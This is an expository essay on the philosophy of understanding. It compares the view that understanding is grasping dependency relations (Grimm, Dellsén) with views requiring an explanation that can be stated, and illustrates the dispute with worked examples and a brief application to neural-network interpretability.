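# Does understanding a system mean grasping what depends on what, or being able to explain it?

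## What is in dispute when we ask what it takes to understand a system?

In epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge, modern philosophers mostly neglected understanding in favour of knowledge of single facts. They returned to it around the end of the twentieth century, and they disagree about what it takes. On one view, a person who understands something has an explanation of it and can state it. On another, understanding something means grasping what depends on what, or how a change in one part would change the other parts. An animal or a small child might grasp this without being able to put it into words. The disagreement also matters to people who study artificial neural networks, because they can already read every number inside a network and have to decide what would count as understanding it.

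The stock example is a spilled cup of coffee. *Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) describes a coffee shop where a woman's knee accidentally jostles her table and spills her coffee. We can add four other people to the story. A customer sees the puddle and knows that the coffee spilled, but has no idea why. A friend hears by phone from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill, and so knows the cause. A toddler saw it happen and now expects a cup to stay upright on a table nobody touches and to fall when somebody bumps the table hard, but she could not tell anyone this. The barista also saw it, expects the same things, and can tell the manager why there is coffee on the floor.

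Nobody thinks the customer understands why the coffee spilled, but philosophers disagree about the friend. Some, including Jonathan Kvanvig, have held that understanding why it spilled is just knowing or understanding *that* it spilled because of the knock, in which case the friend understands. Grimm objects that someone can accept this on trust and still be unable to answer questions that a person who understands should be able to answer, such as whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all.

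This inability is hard to picture in the coffee case, because any adult knows enough about cups to work out the answers, and Grimm claims only that someone could have the knowledge without the ability. *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* recounts a more convincing example from Alison Hills. Someone learns from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer under modern farming methods. If asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she may have no answer. Grimm concedes in the same paper that it may be impossible to accept such a claim with no grasp of it at all. A person who did not see at all that changing the cause would make a difference to the effect might only be repeating a sentence. So the friend on the phone probably has some of the barista's grasp, but much less of it.

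### The terms of the dispute

All of this relies on the idea of a *dependency relation*, in which one thing would be different if another were different. Causation is the obvious kind, but Grimm lists others, taken from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. The properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, and Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of Socrates, although his death did not physically act on her.

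A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. For example, if the knee had missed the table, the coffee would have stayed in the cup. Grimm asks the friend questions whose answers are counterfactuals. He borrows these questions from James Woodward, a philosopher of science who calls them "what if things had been different?" questions, or *what-if questions* for short.

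Not every reliable prediction answers a what-if question. Suppose the knock also rattles a spoon in the saucer a moment before the coffee spills. Anyone who hears the rattle can predict the spill. But if you gently rattle the spoon yourself, nothing spills, because the spill never depended on the spoon. Rattling the spoon yourself is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside so that its value no longer comes from its usual causes. Someone who has noticed only that rattles precede spills will wrongly expect this intervention to spill the coffee.

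A *dependency map* shows such relations, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. Psychologists call it a causal map. Grimm's *Understanding and Transparency* (2015) gives a map for the coffee cup, with nodes for the knee, the spill, the time of day, the music in the shop and the colour of the cup. Only the arrow from the knee to the spill stands for a real dependence. For Grimm, *grasping* means being able to anticipate how changing the value at one node would or would not change the values at the others.

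An *explanation* is an account of why something is so. Everyday English also uses the word for the act of giving that account, which causes a good deal of confusion. Here it means only the account, which a person can have without stating it. *Articulation* is stating an explanation in words or symbols that another person could follow. The barista articulated an explanation when she spoke to the manager, but she may already have had one.

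The coffee cup is a case of *understanding why*, which is understanding a particular event or fact. People also say they understand the New York subway, the presidency, or hydrodynamics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows Kvanvig in calling this *objectual understanding*, because its object is a whole subject or body of information. ("Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" is a third use, but it means little more than that Mary knows it.) Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard think understanding why and objectual understanding differ in kind, while Grimm thinks they differ in degree. On his view, understanding the House of Representatives means having a much bigger map, which covers how a bill becomes law, who may speak and when, and how committees form, and being able to work it in the same way as the small one.

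His view seems right for systems, by which he means things whose parts can take different values and depend on one another. He notes that we can say Paul knows a lot about the subway but doesn't really know the subway. Paul may have memorized the routes, dates and ridership figures without knowing how the parts depend on one another, and more facts of the same sort would not teach him that.

### The map and the city

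In 2014, John Greco distinguished the *object* of understanding, which is the thing understood, from its *vehicle*, which carries the understanding and is easily mistaken for the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates his distinction with a map of Midtown Manhattan. A visitor who reads the map well comes to understand how the streets and landmarks are laid out. Midtown is the object of her understanding, and the map is the vehicle. If she studied the map itself, including its fonts and colours, the map would be the object.

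Greco has not always kept to this usage. In *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (2018), he lists maps, graphs and models among the possible objects of understanding. In 2009, Grimm also leaned towards the view that we understand an abstract representation of the subway, not the tracks and trains. One of his reasons was that we call a person's understanding inaccurate, and a subway cannot be inaccurate. The 2014 distinction answers this, since the inaccuracy belongs to the vehicle. His other reason was that people can understand phlogiston theory, though phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things) does not exist. That looks like one of the unusual cases in which a representation is itself the object.

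The distinction is useful in the coffee shop example. The barista's sentence to the manager is a vehicle. If the toddler understands anything, she has some other vehicle, perhaps a dependency map that she cannot put into words. Anyone who says understanding requires articulation is saying that it must be possible to express it in one particular kind of vehicle, words.

According to one tradition, to understand something is to grasp a relation between sentences, or at least between the contents of beliefs. Kim found this view in Carl Hempel, who held that to explain why a metal bar rusted is to derive a description of the rusting from a law together with statements about the moisture and the metal. The relation one grasps is then a logical one, and a creature without beliefs in the form of such statements would have nothing to grasp. Kim called this explanatory internalism and contrasted it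 with externalism, on which one grasps a relation in the world between the moisture and the rust. Michael Strevens's view is somewhere between the two. He holds that we grasp the derivation, and that a derivation of the right sort mirrors the causal process.

### Two questions

"Does understanding require explanation?" combines two questions: whether someone who understands a thing must *possess* an explanation of it, and whether she must be able to *state* one. These can have different answers, and three of the four possible combinations are coherent.

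| Must she have an explanation? | Must she be able to state it? | Coherent? | Who roughly holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Linda Zagzebski; Pritchard, as Grimm reads him; probably Greco |
| Yes | No | Yes | David Lewis and Kim, on the face of it; Grimm, if a dependency map counts as an explanation |
| No | No | Yes | Grimm, if it does not; anyone who thinks that skilled handling of a thing can be enough |
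| No | Yes | No | Nobody: whoever can state an explanation of her own already has one |

The table is only approximate. Zagzebski ties understanding to an ability to articulate one's reasons. Pritchard asks for grounds that a person can reach by reflection, and Grimm turns this into a demand that she be able to offer an answer to "why?". Greco defines understanding as systematic knowledge of dependence relations, which by itself requires no speech, but he also defines having an explanation as being able to cite those relations. If citing means saying, then on his definition nobody has an explanation that she cannot give, and the second row of the table is empty.

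Lewis and Kim are in that row because of how they describe possession. Lewis holds that one understands an event by possessing information about its causes in the form of a proposition, and Kim holds that "having" an explanation means knowing a certain proposition to be true. Neither formulation includes saying the proposition aloud.

Grimm appears twice because the first question is partly about what "explanation" means. He denies that understanding requires articulation, because infants and animals seem to understand things they can't articulate. Whether these infants have explanations depends on what counts as one. If an accurate map with an arrow from knee to spill counts as an explanation of why the coffee spilled, they do. If an explanation has to be a proposition, they may not, since Grimm holds that we first grasp the relation itself, and the proposition describing it comes second.

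A substantive disagreement remains even once the word is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a person could grasp a causal structure directly, by manipulating a thing with her hands, and only later represent it in her mind. At first, she would have no account of it, spoken or silent. People who agree on every definition above could still disagree about whether she already understands the thing or is only good at handling it.

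These two questions are also separate from the one that has taken up most of the philosophical literature, whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists Grimm and Greco among those who say that it is, and Zagzebski, Pritchard and Hills among those who say that it is not. Yet Grimm and Greco seem to disagree about whether one must be able to cite an explanation. Settling whether understanding is knowledge would not tell us what to say about the toddler.

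### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The *inputs* are numbers that encode, say, the brightness of each point in a photograph or the words of a sentence. They pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple rule to the sum. The resulting number, called the unit's *activation*, goes to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for "cat" or for each possible next word.

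Suppose a single unit has two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −1, no constant, and a rule that any negative sum becomes zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the first input were 4, the sum would be −1 and the activation would still be 0. If the first input were still 2 but the second were 0, the sum and the activation would both be 1. Anyone who can follow this grasps how the unit works.

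Developers set a network's weights through *training* rather than by hand. They typically start from random weights, run the network on many examples, and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm then works out whether a tiny increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the network may recognise cats or write passable prose. Large networks have many billions of weights, and nobody decides during training what a given unit is for.

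*Interpretability* is the research that tries to understand how trained networks produce their outputs. Its researchers have better access to the systems they study than biologists do. Given a network's files, they can read every weight, record every activation for any input, and set an activation to any value and run the rest of the network to see what changes. In that sense, they can answer any what-if question about the network. But they can get the answer by running the network without being able to predict it, just as Paul could find out what happens when a signal fails at Times Square by waiting for one to fail.

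Size is part of the difficulty. The other part is that a dependency map needs nodes. In the coffee shop, we already had the knee, the table and the cup. A network has billions of numbers and no labels. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, while something a person would naturally name, such as the subject of a sentence, may show up only in a pattern across many units. A complete list of weights and activations is more like a record of the position of every molecule in the coffee shop. Someone could read that record for a long time without learning that the woman had knocked the table.

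## What does it mean to grasp a dependency relation?

Duncan Pritchard describes a family that comes home to find their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and believes him when he says that faulty wiring caused it. Pritchard thinks the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". If he is right, understanding why something happened takes more than knowing its cause.

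Grimm replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause. The boy might simply assent to the statement that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might also see how the wiring and the fire are related, and so realise that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound (other things being equal). In that case he has grasped the relation between them, which Grimm thinks is enough for some understanding. He calls this the modal model. Philosophers use "modal" to describe whatever concerns how things could or could not have been.

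Grimm gets the idea from arithmetic. Suppose you add 207 and 86 on a calculator, and it shows 293. You now know the sum, but you haven't seen that it has to be 293. If a mathematician assures you that the sum is necessarily 293, you accept one more truth on trust, still without seeing it for yourself. Laurence BonJour, who thinks that reason can show us such things directly, used to assume that what we see in these cases is a proposition. He later called this a serious mistake, because Paul Boghossian had reminded him of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument without seeing that the conclusion follows. Accepting more statements never makes the tortoise see it. Grimm thinks the same is true of causes, though he says his view of causes could survive even if BonJour is wrong about arithmetic.

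Pritchard could reply that even if the boy sees that sound wires would have prevented the fire, he still doesn't understand it, because unlike the chief he has no idea what it was about the wires that started it. Grimm answers that when he chops an onion and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why. The onion is responsible, and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could add that chopping breaks down certain sulphur compounds and releases them into the air, so she would know that another vegetable with the same compounds would also make his eyes water, and that an onion without them would not. But it would be odd to conclude that only the chemist understands. If understanding watering eyes took chemistry, then by the same reasoning understanding the chemistry would take physics, and hardly anybody would understand anything. So Grimm says that the chemist understands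 more than he does, and the chief more than the boy.

The onion is a better example for him than the fire. An experienced cook can answer many questions about onions, such as whether it would help to stand further back or to chop a carrot instead. The boy may be able to answer only one question about the wiring, and he can get that answer from the word "because". If I tell you that the blick florped because of the dax, you can work out that without the dax there would probably have been no florping, even though you know nothing about blicks. The boy would have to guess whether the house would have burned down with the electricity switched off, or whether new light bulbs would have saved it. He understands only slightly more than nothing, so it's understandable that Pritchard treated him as having no understanding.

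Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it, which differs from knowing how things would vary. On that account, the boy's trouble might be that he can't recognise faulty wiring. That is probably also true of him, but an electrician's apprentice could learn to spot frayed wires before he had any idea what they do.

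### Running the map

The questions about light bulbs and carrots are Woodward's what-if questions, and we can use them to test whether someone has grasped a dependency. The right answer is often that nothing would change. A cook who blames his shirt as well as the onion is wrong about the shirt, even though he is right about the onion.

In his later paper, Grimm takes the idea of a dependency map from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn about causes. Each node on the map can take different values. In his coffee shop example, the node for the knee could have just two values, bump and no bump. It could also have a range of values for bumps of different force, and then the node for the spill might range from a few drops to the whole cup. The coffee would not have spilled if someone had glued the cup to the table, but Grimm would leave the glue off the map because context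 usually determines which factors are only background conditions.

Since the nodes are slots, the same map covers what happened and many things that didn't. Grimm calls such maps "mobile", and he concludes that accepting a map as accurate isn't enough for understanding. Suppose a homeowner has memorized her house's wiring diagram and has it on excellent authority that every line is correct. If she can't work out which lights will go off when she pulls the third fuse, she doesn't understand the wiring. She needs to be able to change one value in her head and anticipate what happens to the rest.

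### Seeing the needle and setting it

A barometer is like the spoon that rattles before the coffee spills, except that we can put numbers on the difference between seeing a change and making one. Suppose that on any given day the air pressure is low with probability 0.3 and high with probability 0.7, and that the needle always follows the pressure. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The map has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, and no arrow between the needle and the storm. A hundred typical days would look like this:

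| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Needle high | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

If you see that the barometer's needle is low, only the first row matters, and the probability of a storm is 24/30, or 0.8.

Now suppose that you open the case every morning and push the needle to low with your finger, whatever the weather. This is an intervention, so you have to rub out the arrow from the pressure to the needle. You haven't touched the pressure itself. It is still low on 30 days in a hundred, and 24 of those days have storms. It is high on the other 70, and seven of those have storms. The needle is at low on all hundred days, so the probability of a storm when you force it there is

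0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

Pushing the needle to high also leaves the probability of a storm at 0.31, which is how often storms happen anyway. If you had seen the needle go to high by itself, the probability would be only 0.1.

Someone who knows only the 0.8 can still forecast well as long as nobody tampers with the barometer, but she cannot work out the 0.31 that applies when somebody does. If she uses 0.8 for both cases, she will think that she can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. Watching for longer won't correct her, because the table would look the same if the needle caused the weather, with storms on 80% of the days when it was low and 10% of the days when it was high. She would learn much more from a month of moving the needle herself than from a million days of watching. She needs the map to know which arrow to remove when someone moves the needle by hand.

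Telling her the second number too wouldn't help much. Suppose the climate changes and low pressure becomes as common as high pressure. If nobody has touched the needle, a low reading still means a storm with probability 0.8, but if someone forces the needle low, the probability of a storm is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Someone who can use the map can easily work this out, while someone who has only memorized the two numbers will still answer 0.31.

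### How much of the map?

According to Finnur Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation*, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, or of the parts of it that matter in the context. Her degree of understanding is proportional to how accurate and comprehensive that model is.

A dependency model is a dependency map plus a key that matches its parts to things in the world. Almost anything can carry the information, including a physical object, such as Watson and Crick's model of DNA, or a set of equations. Equations become a model only once someone has decided what their variables stand for, for example that *x* is the number of hares. A model is inaccurate if it misrepresents a dependence, and less than comprehensive if it leaves one out. In the barometer example, a model with an arrow from the needle to the storm is inaccurate.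 Someone who has never considered whether the needle affects the weather has a less comprehensive model than someone who knows that it doesn't. So for Dellsén, learning that two things are independent can increase understanding, which is one of his reasons for thinking that understanding can grow without any new explanation.

Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict. A scientist may accept some errors to cover more of the system, which Dellsén calls idealization, or leave things out to avoid errors, which he calls abstraction. Either can improve her understanding if she gains more than she loses. "Proportional" is a strong word for this, since Dellsén gives no units for accuracy or comprehensiveness and no rule for trading one against the other. We can often use his definition to judge who understands a thing better, but we may not be able to when one person's model is more accurate and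 the other's is more comprehensive.

In ordinary speech, we usually say that people understand something or that they don't, without mentioning degrees. Dellsén thinks that we then have a threshold in mind, which depends on the context. A physician, a psychologist and an ecologist would each expect something different from a person who claims to understand human mating. Grimm similarly guesses that a person who has 40% of a structure right might count as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam. Thresholds also make Pritchard's verdict on the boy easier for Grimm to accept, because the boy may have a little understanding and still fall below any threshold that we would use in talking about house fires.

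Dellsén deliberately leaves "grasp" open, using it for whatever relation turns out to hold between a mind and a model. He allows that the mind might hold the model as a set of propositions. Without something like Grimm's requirement that a person be able to use the map to work out how a change in one part would affect the others, the owner who learned her wiring diagram by heart might count as grasping it.

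His definition also doesn't require a person to have acquired her model in a respectable way. Grimm seems to have changed his mind about this. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined someone in a room full of falsified history books who happens to pick up the only accurate one. In his earlier paper, Grimm was inclined to agree that this reader could come to understand the past from it. In the later paper, he requires a reliable connection between the map and the world. Otherwise, someone who believed in reading animal entrails could come to understand something the one time in a million that the entrails happened to point to its real cause.

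### Hares and lynx

The most recent criticism of Dellsén comes from people who like his general idea. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, argue that a model can be accurate and comprehensive and still give someone only a layperson's understanding. Their example is the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of a predator and its prey change over time:

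dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here *x* is the number of hares and *y* the number of lynx, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. Without lynx, the hares multiply at rate α, and β measures how heavily the lynx prey on them. The lynx gain δ for each hare eaten and die at rate γ.

A simple dependency map of the hare and lynx populations would have arrows from the hares' natural growth rate and from predation to the growth of the hare population, and arrows from the lynx's death rate and from what they eat to the growth of the lynx population. The map includes all the relevant factors and has no false arrows. But the equations also imply that the two populations rise and fall in a cycle, and you can't tell this from the arrows.

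To see the cycle, we can use made-up numbers. If α = 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.4, the first equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − 0.1y), so the hares decline whenever there are more than 10 lynx. The second becomes dy/dt = y(0.02x − 0.4), so the lynx decline whenever there are fewer than 20 hares. If we start with 30 hares and 12 lynx, the hares decline, but the lynx still have enough to eat and increase until there are fewer than 20 hares. Then the lynx decline too, and once there are fewer than 10 of them, the hares recover and the cycle repeats. If we added a term to slow the hares' growth as they ran out of grass, both populations could settle at steady numbers instead, even though the arrows between hares and lynx would be the same.

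Linnemann and Michels propose a further measure, scientific model embeddedness, which is roughly how much of the information in the accepted scientific models a person's dependency model preserves. This handles the example, but it seems roundabout. Arrows alone would not have given us 0.31 for the barometer either, because we also needed to know how strongly each thing depended on the others. And a person who can't say whether the lynx will increase next year can't run the map in Grimm's sense. It would be simpler to require the map to include the rules that go with its arrows, and to count getting these rules right as part of accuracy. Linnemann and Michels consider extending accuracy this way, but prefer a separate measure because scientists sometimes have several conflicting models of the same thing. Their measure also needs some adjustment for Lotka and Volterra themselves, who had no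 accepted model to be close to.

Their other criticism is harder to answer. Scientists usually know where their models stop working, and Dellsén's definition gives them no credit for this. A student who treats a basketball as a single point that doesn't spin can get a reasonable estimate of the angle at which to throw it. Someone with a scientific understanding of the throw also knows that this model is useless for advice about spin. Biologists who count the fish in a lake with a net should know that their count leaves out fish small enough to swim through the mesh. Linnemann and Michels would add such information to the dependency model as a second component, and no amount of detail in a scientific model would then count as genuine understanding where the model doesn't apply.

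A bigger map could include some of this. The catch depends on the size of the mesh, so we could add a node for the net. Carrying the barometer up a mountain makes the needle drop with no storm on the way, so we could add a node for altitude. It is less clear what node would represent the fact that a basketball isn't a point. That fact is about how the map relates to the ball, and Linnemann and Michels seem right that someone could use the map perfectly without knowing it. Whether that person understands the throw depends partly on how we choose to use the word "understand."

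### Is grasping anything more than knowing?

Kareem Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, argues that we don't need a special theory of scientific understanding, because a good theory of how we know scientific explanations would already cover everything worth saying about it. He calls this view the "explanatory model of understanding" (EMU). In the version he defends, understanding why something happened means knowing that it happened, knowing the facts that explain it, and knowing the correct explanatory link between the two. He doesn't deny that this takes abilities, but he says they are "nothing over and above the reliable cognitive abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation".

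Mark Newman imagines a woman who has learned by rote that a difference in air pressure above and below an aeroplane's wing explains why it can fly. She can't explain how a hang-glider stays up. Another woman can tell which properties of the wing matter, so she can also see how the hang-glider flies. Newman says that the first woman knows the explanation but only the second understands it. Khalifa replies that the second simply knows more. She knows the explanation for the hang-glider as well as the aeroplane, and she probably knows a more detailed version of the link between air pressure and flight.

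Emily Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing kinds of ability. She changes Pritchard's story so that a box of old 9-volt batteries starts the fire. When the fire marshal explains this to the homeowner, he remembers the jolt he got as a child from touching one with his tongue, and he sees that tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire. The homeowner tells his daughter only that old batteries caught fire, so she knows the cause of the fire but doesn't understand why it happened.

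To describe what the father can do that the daughter can't, Sullivan takes a demanding list of abilities from Alison Hills. It includes following an explanation, giving it in your own words, inferring the effect from the cause, and doing the same in similar cases. Many philosophers have concluded from such lists that understanding is a kind of know-how. Sullivan points out that a potter's ability to centre clay involves her hands, and that she couldn't acquire it just by watching instructional videos. Nothing on Hills's list is like this. Following an explanation is like understanding any other sentence, and drawing a conclusion is like a detective judging that a witness is trustworthy. These are abilities to form true beliefs, and we need them for ordinary knowledge too.

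Grimm can accept much of this. He also thinks that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and grasping a dependency, as he describes it, doesn't require physical manipulation. He adds that if nobody can really accept a causal statement without such a grasp, this supports his view. He was answering Pritchard and Hills, but the reply works here too. If the abilities involved in ordinary causal knowledge already include grasping, then grasping is common, but understanding still consists of it.

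But it's doubtful that they always include it. Sullivan suggests that the ability to handle similar cases is a condition on knowledge in general, because a person who knows what caused the fire must also get things right if conditions are slightly different. This could mean that her belief would have been different if the facts had been different, or that she can say what would have happened in that case. The daughter's belief passes the first test. If the box had contained AA batteries, which in Sullivan's story would not have started a fire, she would never have heard that batteries burned her house down and would not have believed it. This helps to make her belief knowledge. But Sullivan herself says that the daughter can't answer any question except what the cause was, so she can't say what AA batteries would have done. The forecaster is in the same position. Her forecasts reliably follow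 the pressure, but she is wrong about what would happen if she pushed the needle.

Khalifa has a better answer to the forecaster, which is that she knows what goes with the storms but doesn't know any explanation of them. If we tell her about the pressure and the two arrows, she will know the explanatory link, and on his view she will then understand. But suppose she learns all this by rote and still says 0.8 when we ask about pushing the needle. Khalifa could say that she is missing another proposition, that the answer is 0.31. After the climate changes, she will be missing the proposition that it is 0.45. The answer varies with the three probabilities, so nobody could learn every answer one at a time. At some point she has to work the answers out from the few things she already knows.

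Khalifa can say that working out what would happen after a change is just inference, which he already counts among the abilities that knowledge involves. That seems fair. But then he and Grimm would test the forecaster the same way, by changing something and asking her what happens next, and would fail her for the same wrong answers. They would disagree only about whether the things she works from have to be propositions.

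## Must someone who understands have an explanation, and be able to state it?

Although a person may know something without knowing that she knows it, Linda Zagzebski holds that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands" (quoted in Grimm (2006), *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*). For Zagzebski, understanding means seeing how pieces of information fit together, and it is natural to think that whatever we see in this way must be open to view in our own minds. She concludes that people with sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

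Grimm's counterexample is a refrigerator that has stopped working. You open the door, notice that the light is off and the inside is warm, and find that the plug is out. You think you understand why it stopped. But it may have short-circuited, and somebody may then have unplugged it for fear of a fire. In that case you don't understand why it stopped, and you couldn't discover your mistake by introspection. You could say that you at least understand that refrigerators need electricity, but introspection can't confirm that either, because it is also a claim about how the world works. Zagzebski also argues that people who share a practice can find and correct one another's mistakes, to which Grimm replies that astrology is a practice too.

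Duncan Pritchard's version is more modest. He accepts that understanding something requires getting the world right, and not by a lucky guess, but he thinks it also requires good grounds that the person can reach by reflection. Grimm suggests that he has in mind a contrast with the chicken-sexer, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but has no idea how he does it. Many philosophers would still say that the chicken-sexer knows a particular chick is male. But nobody would say that a self-proclaimed expert on the American Civil War understands it if she can't say why the southern states seceded or why they lost.

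This contrast is less convincing than it looks, because we ask the chicken-sexer for his evidence and the expert for the causes of the war. She could forget every document she had read and still understand the war, and he has never claimed to understand why the chick is male. It would be fairer to compare the expert with a farmhand who can always start a temperamental tractor but can't tell you how. It is much less obvious that the farmhand understands nothing about the tractor.

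The Civil War is also an unusual case. Its causes include elections, laws and the price of cotton, and it is hard to see how anybody could keep track of how these depended on one another without using words. A farmhand can find out what the choke does by pulling it, but nobody can experiment on the Missouri Compromise in that way. So if the expert can't say anything about the war, that is excellent evidence that she doesn't grasp it, but it doesn't show that being able to talk about something is part of grasping it.

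Sullivan's list of abilities comes from Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016), and only some of them require words. Explaining something in your own words does, or at least it requires signs or drawings. Following someone else's explanation requires understanding words but not producing them.

The other abilities don't seem to need language. Suppose someone understands that a pipe burst because the water in it froze. If she takes a bottle of beer out of the freezer before it bursts, she has drawn the right conclusion in a similar case. If she finds water on the kitchen floor in January and goes straight to the uninsulated pipe, she has found the right reason. Hills also expects her to be able to give that reason, but that requires words only if giving a reason means telling it to someone.

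The list describes well what adults can usually do when they understand something, but it is less convincing as a list of what everyone who understands must be able to do. Suppose a plumber has a stroke that destroys his speech and writing but nothing else, and he still wraps the right pipes every autumn. It would be strange to say that he no longer understands why pipes burst.

### What reflection can reach

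In "Understanding and Transparency", Grimm says that someone who understands a system needs an accurate map of it, a grasp of how the map works, and a reliable connection between the map and the world. He then asks which of these that person can confirm by reflection alone.

She can't confirm that the map is accurate. Nobody can discover by introspection whether it was faulty wiring that burned down her house. Grimm also mentions Simpson's paradox, in which the totals point to one causal conclusion and the groups that make up the totals point to the opposite one. To see how this works, suppose that a doctor has the records of 200 patients, half of whom took a certain drug (the numbers are made up):

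| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 of 10 recovered | 72 of 90 recovered |
| Severe cases | 36 of 90 recovered | 3 of 10 recovered |
| All cases | 45 of 100 recovered | 75 of 100 recovered |

If she sees only the bottom row, she will probably conclude that the drug does harm. But among the mild cases the recovery rate was 90% with the drug and 80% without it, and among the severe cases it was 40% with the drug and 30% without. If nothing else differed between the patients, the drug helped both groups, and the totals are misleading only because her colleagues gave it mostly to people who were already very ill. Even if she remembers that totals can mislead, she will have to go back to the files to find out whether these do, because she can't work it out from the bottom row alone.

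Reflection doesn't get much further with reliability. Someone who knows probability theory may see that her data would support a conclusion if they were representative, but she can't see by reflection that they are. Grimm's earlier paper has a case in which a person's map is accurate and only the reliable connection is missing. Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut on his anvil. It shatters, and she concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but only because he forgot to heat the anvil that day. Normally the anvil is so hot that the chestnuts explode by themselves, and he amuses himself by timing his hammer to graze each one as it goes off. If Becky watched him do that, she would draw the same conclusion every time and be wrong. Grimm thinks that she doesn't understand why the first chestnut shattered either. Even if he is wrong about that, all the chestnuts look the same to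 Becky, so she can't tell by reflection which one she has got right.

Grimm does find a kind of transparency in the grasp itself, though not the kind Zagzebski wanted. Someone who grasps that the knock caused the spill can "see through" the situation in front of her to other possible ones, and see that without the knock the coffee would have stayed in the cup. She doesn't need to think about her own thoughts to do this, so Grimm concludes that animals and young children may be able to do it too.

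Most of his case against Pritchard rests on infants and animals. He describes an eleven-month-old who sees a toy on a stand, pushes the stand, and gets the toy when it falls. The next time she sees a toy on a stand, she will push again. She won't suppose that the music or a watching playmate made the first toy fall. He also cites experiments on infants, rats and crows. If such creatures have accurate maps that they can't put into words, then understanding doesn't require being able to state one's grounds.

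An opponent can reply that this isn't really understanding. Wesley Salmon held that understanding why things happen requires seeing the mechanisms that produce them, and the child knows nothing about friction or centres of gravity. Grimm answers as he did in the onion example, where a cook can tell that the onion is making his eyes water without knowing any chemistry.

Thomas Hurka sets a different requirement. He says that a dog can know that a ball is falling but can't understand why, because it can't connect the fall to more abstract truths about why bodies fall. Grimm replies that laws help us understand because they contain information about dependencies. From Newton's second law, f = ma, we can work out how the force on a body of a given mass would differ if its acceleration were different. A toddler who expects things to topple when she pushes what they stand on has a narrower generalisation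 of the same kind. Hurka could object that hers is too narrow, since Newton's law also covers the tides and the planets. But few adults can connect a falling ball to anything more fundamental than the word "gravity", so a standard that high would imply that most adults don't understand why the ball falls either.

We could also divide understanding into animal and reflective kinds, as Ernest Sosa does with knowledge. Grimm doesn't object, but he points out that this would undercut a common reason for being interested in understanding. Some philosophers turned to it because knowledge had come to seem too easy to come by. If an animal can know things just by reliably tracking its surroundings, then knowledge is good in roughly the way that a working thermometer is good. If understanding also has an easy kind, then what these philosophers value is reflection, which reflective knowledge has too.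 Grimm suggests that being able to explain may instead be a requirement for wisdom. We go to wise people for advice, and it would be odd to call someone wise who couldn't give any.

A published reply defends Zagzebski by weakening her requirement so that a person's understanding only has to be accessible to conscious reflection. According to the reply, it always is, because we come to understand things by solving problems on our research agendas, and unless a problem is trivial, we have to reflect on the best way to solve it.

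This is a fair description of many scientists, but someone can reflect carefully on how to solve a problem without having access to what makes the solution correct. The person with the warm refrigerator also reflected when she decided to look for a cause and checked the plug. A mechanic can deliberately try one thing after another on an engine for years and come to understand it very well without being able to put that understanding into words. It is unclear whether the description fits the toddler, who has a problem to solve but no real research agenda.

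### Explanations that nobody has stated

Someone who understands might need to have an explanation even if she needn't be able to state it. This weaker demand is old. Höhl notes in *Scientific Understanding* that some scholars would translate the Greek word *epistēmē* as "understanding" instead of "knowledge". Höhl adds that, according to Jonathan Lear, Aristotle thought having *epistēmē* of a thing requires grasping its cause or explanation.

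Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends a modern version that he calls the simple view, on which a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. The explanation has to be correct, so creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year don't understand how the canyon formed, even though they may follow every step of their explanation. The person also has to grasp the explanation and not merely know it. Someone might learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion without seeing how, and Strevens says that she doesn't yet understand Kepler's laws. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions with the right structure, and he thinks that tables of statistics and causal graphs can be put in that form.

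The best-known attack on this demand is Peter Lipton's "Understanding Without Explanation" (2009). Lipton identifies understanding with the benefits an explanation brings, which he takes to be knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility, and how different things are unified. If we can get one of these benefits another way, we can understand something without having an explanation of it.

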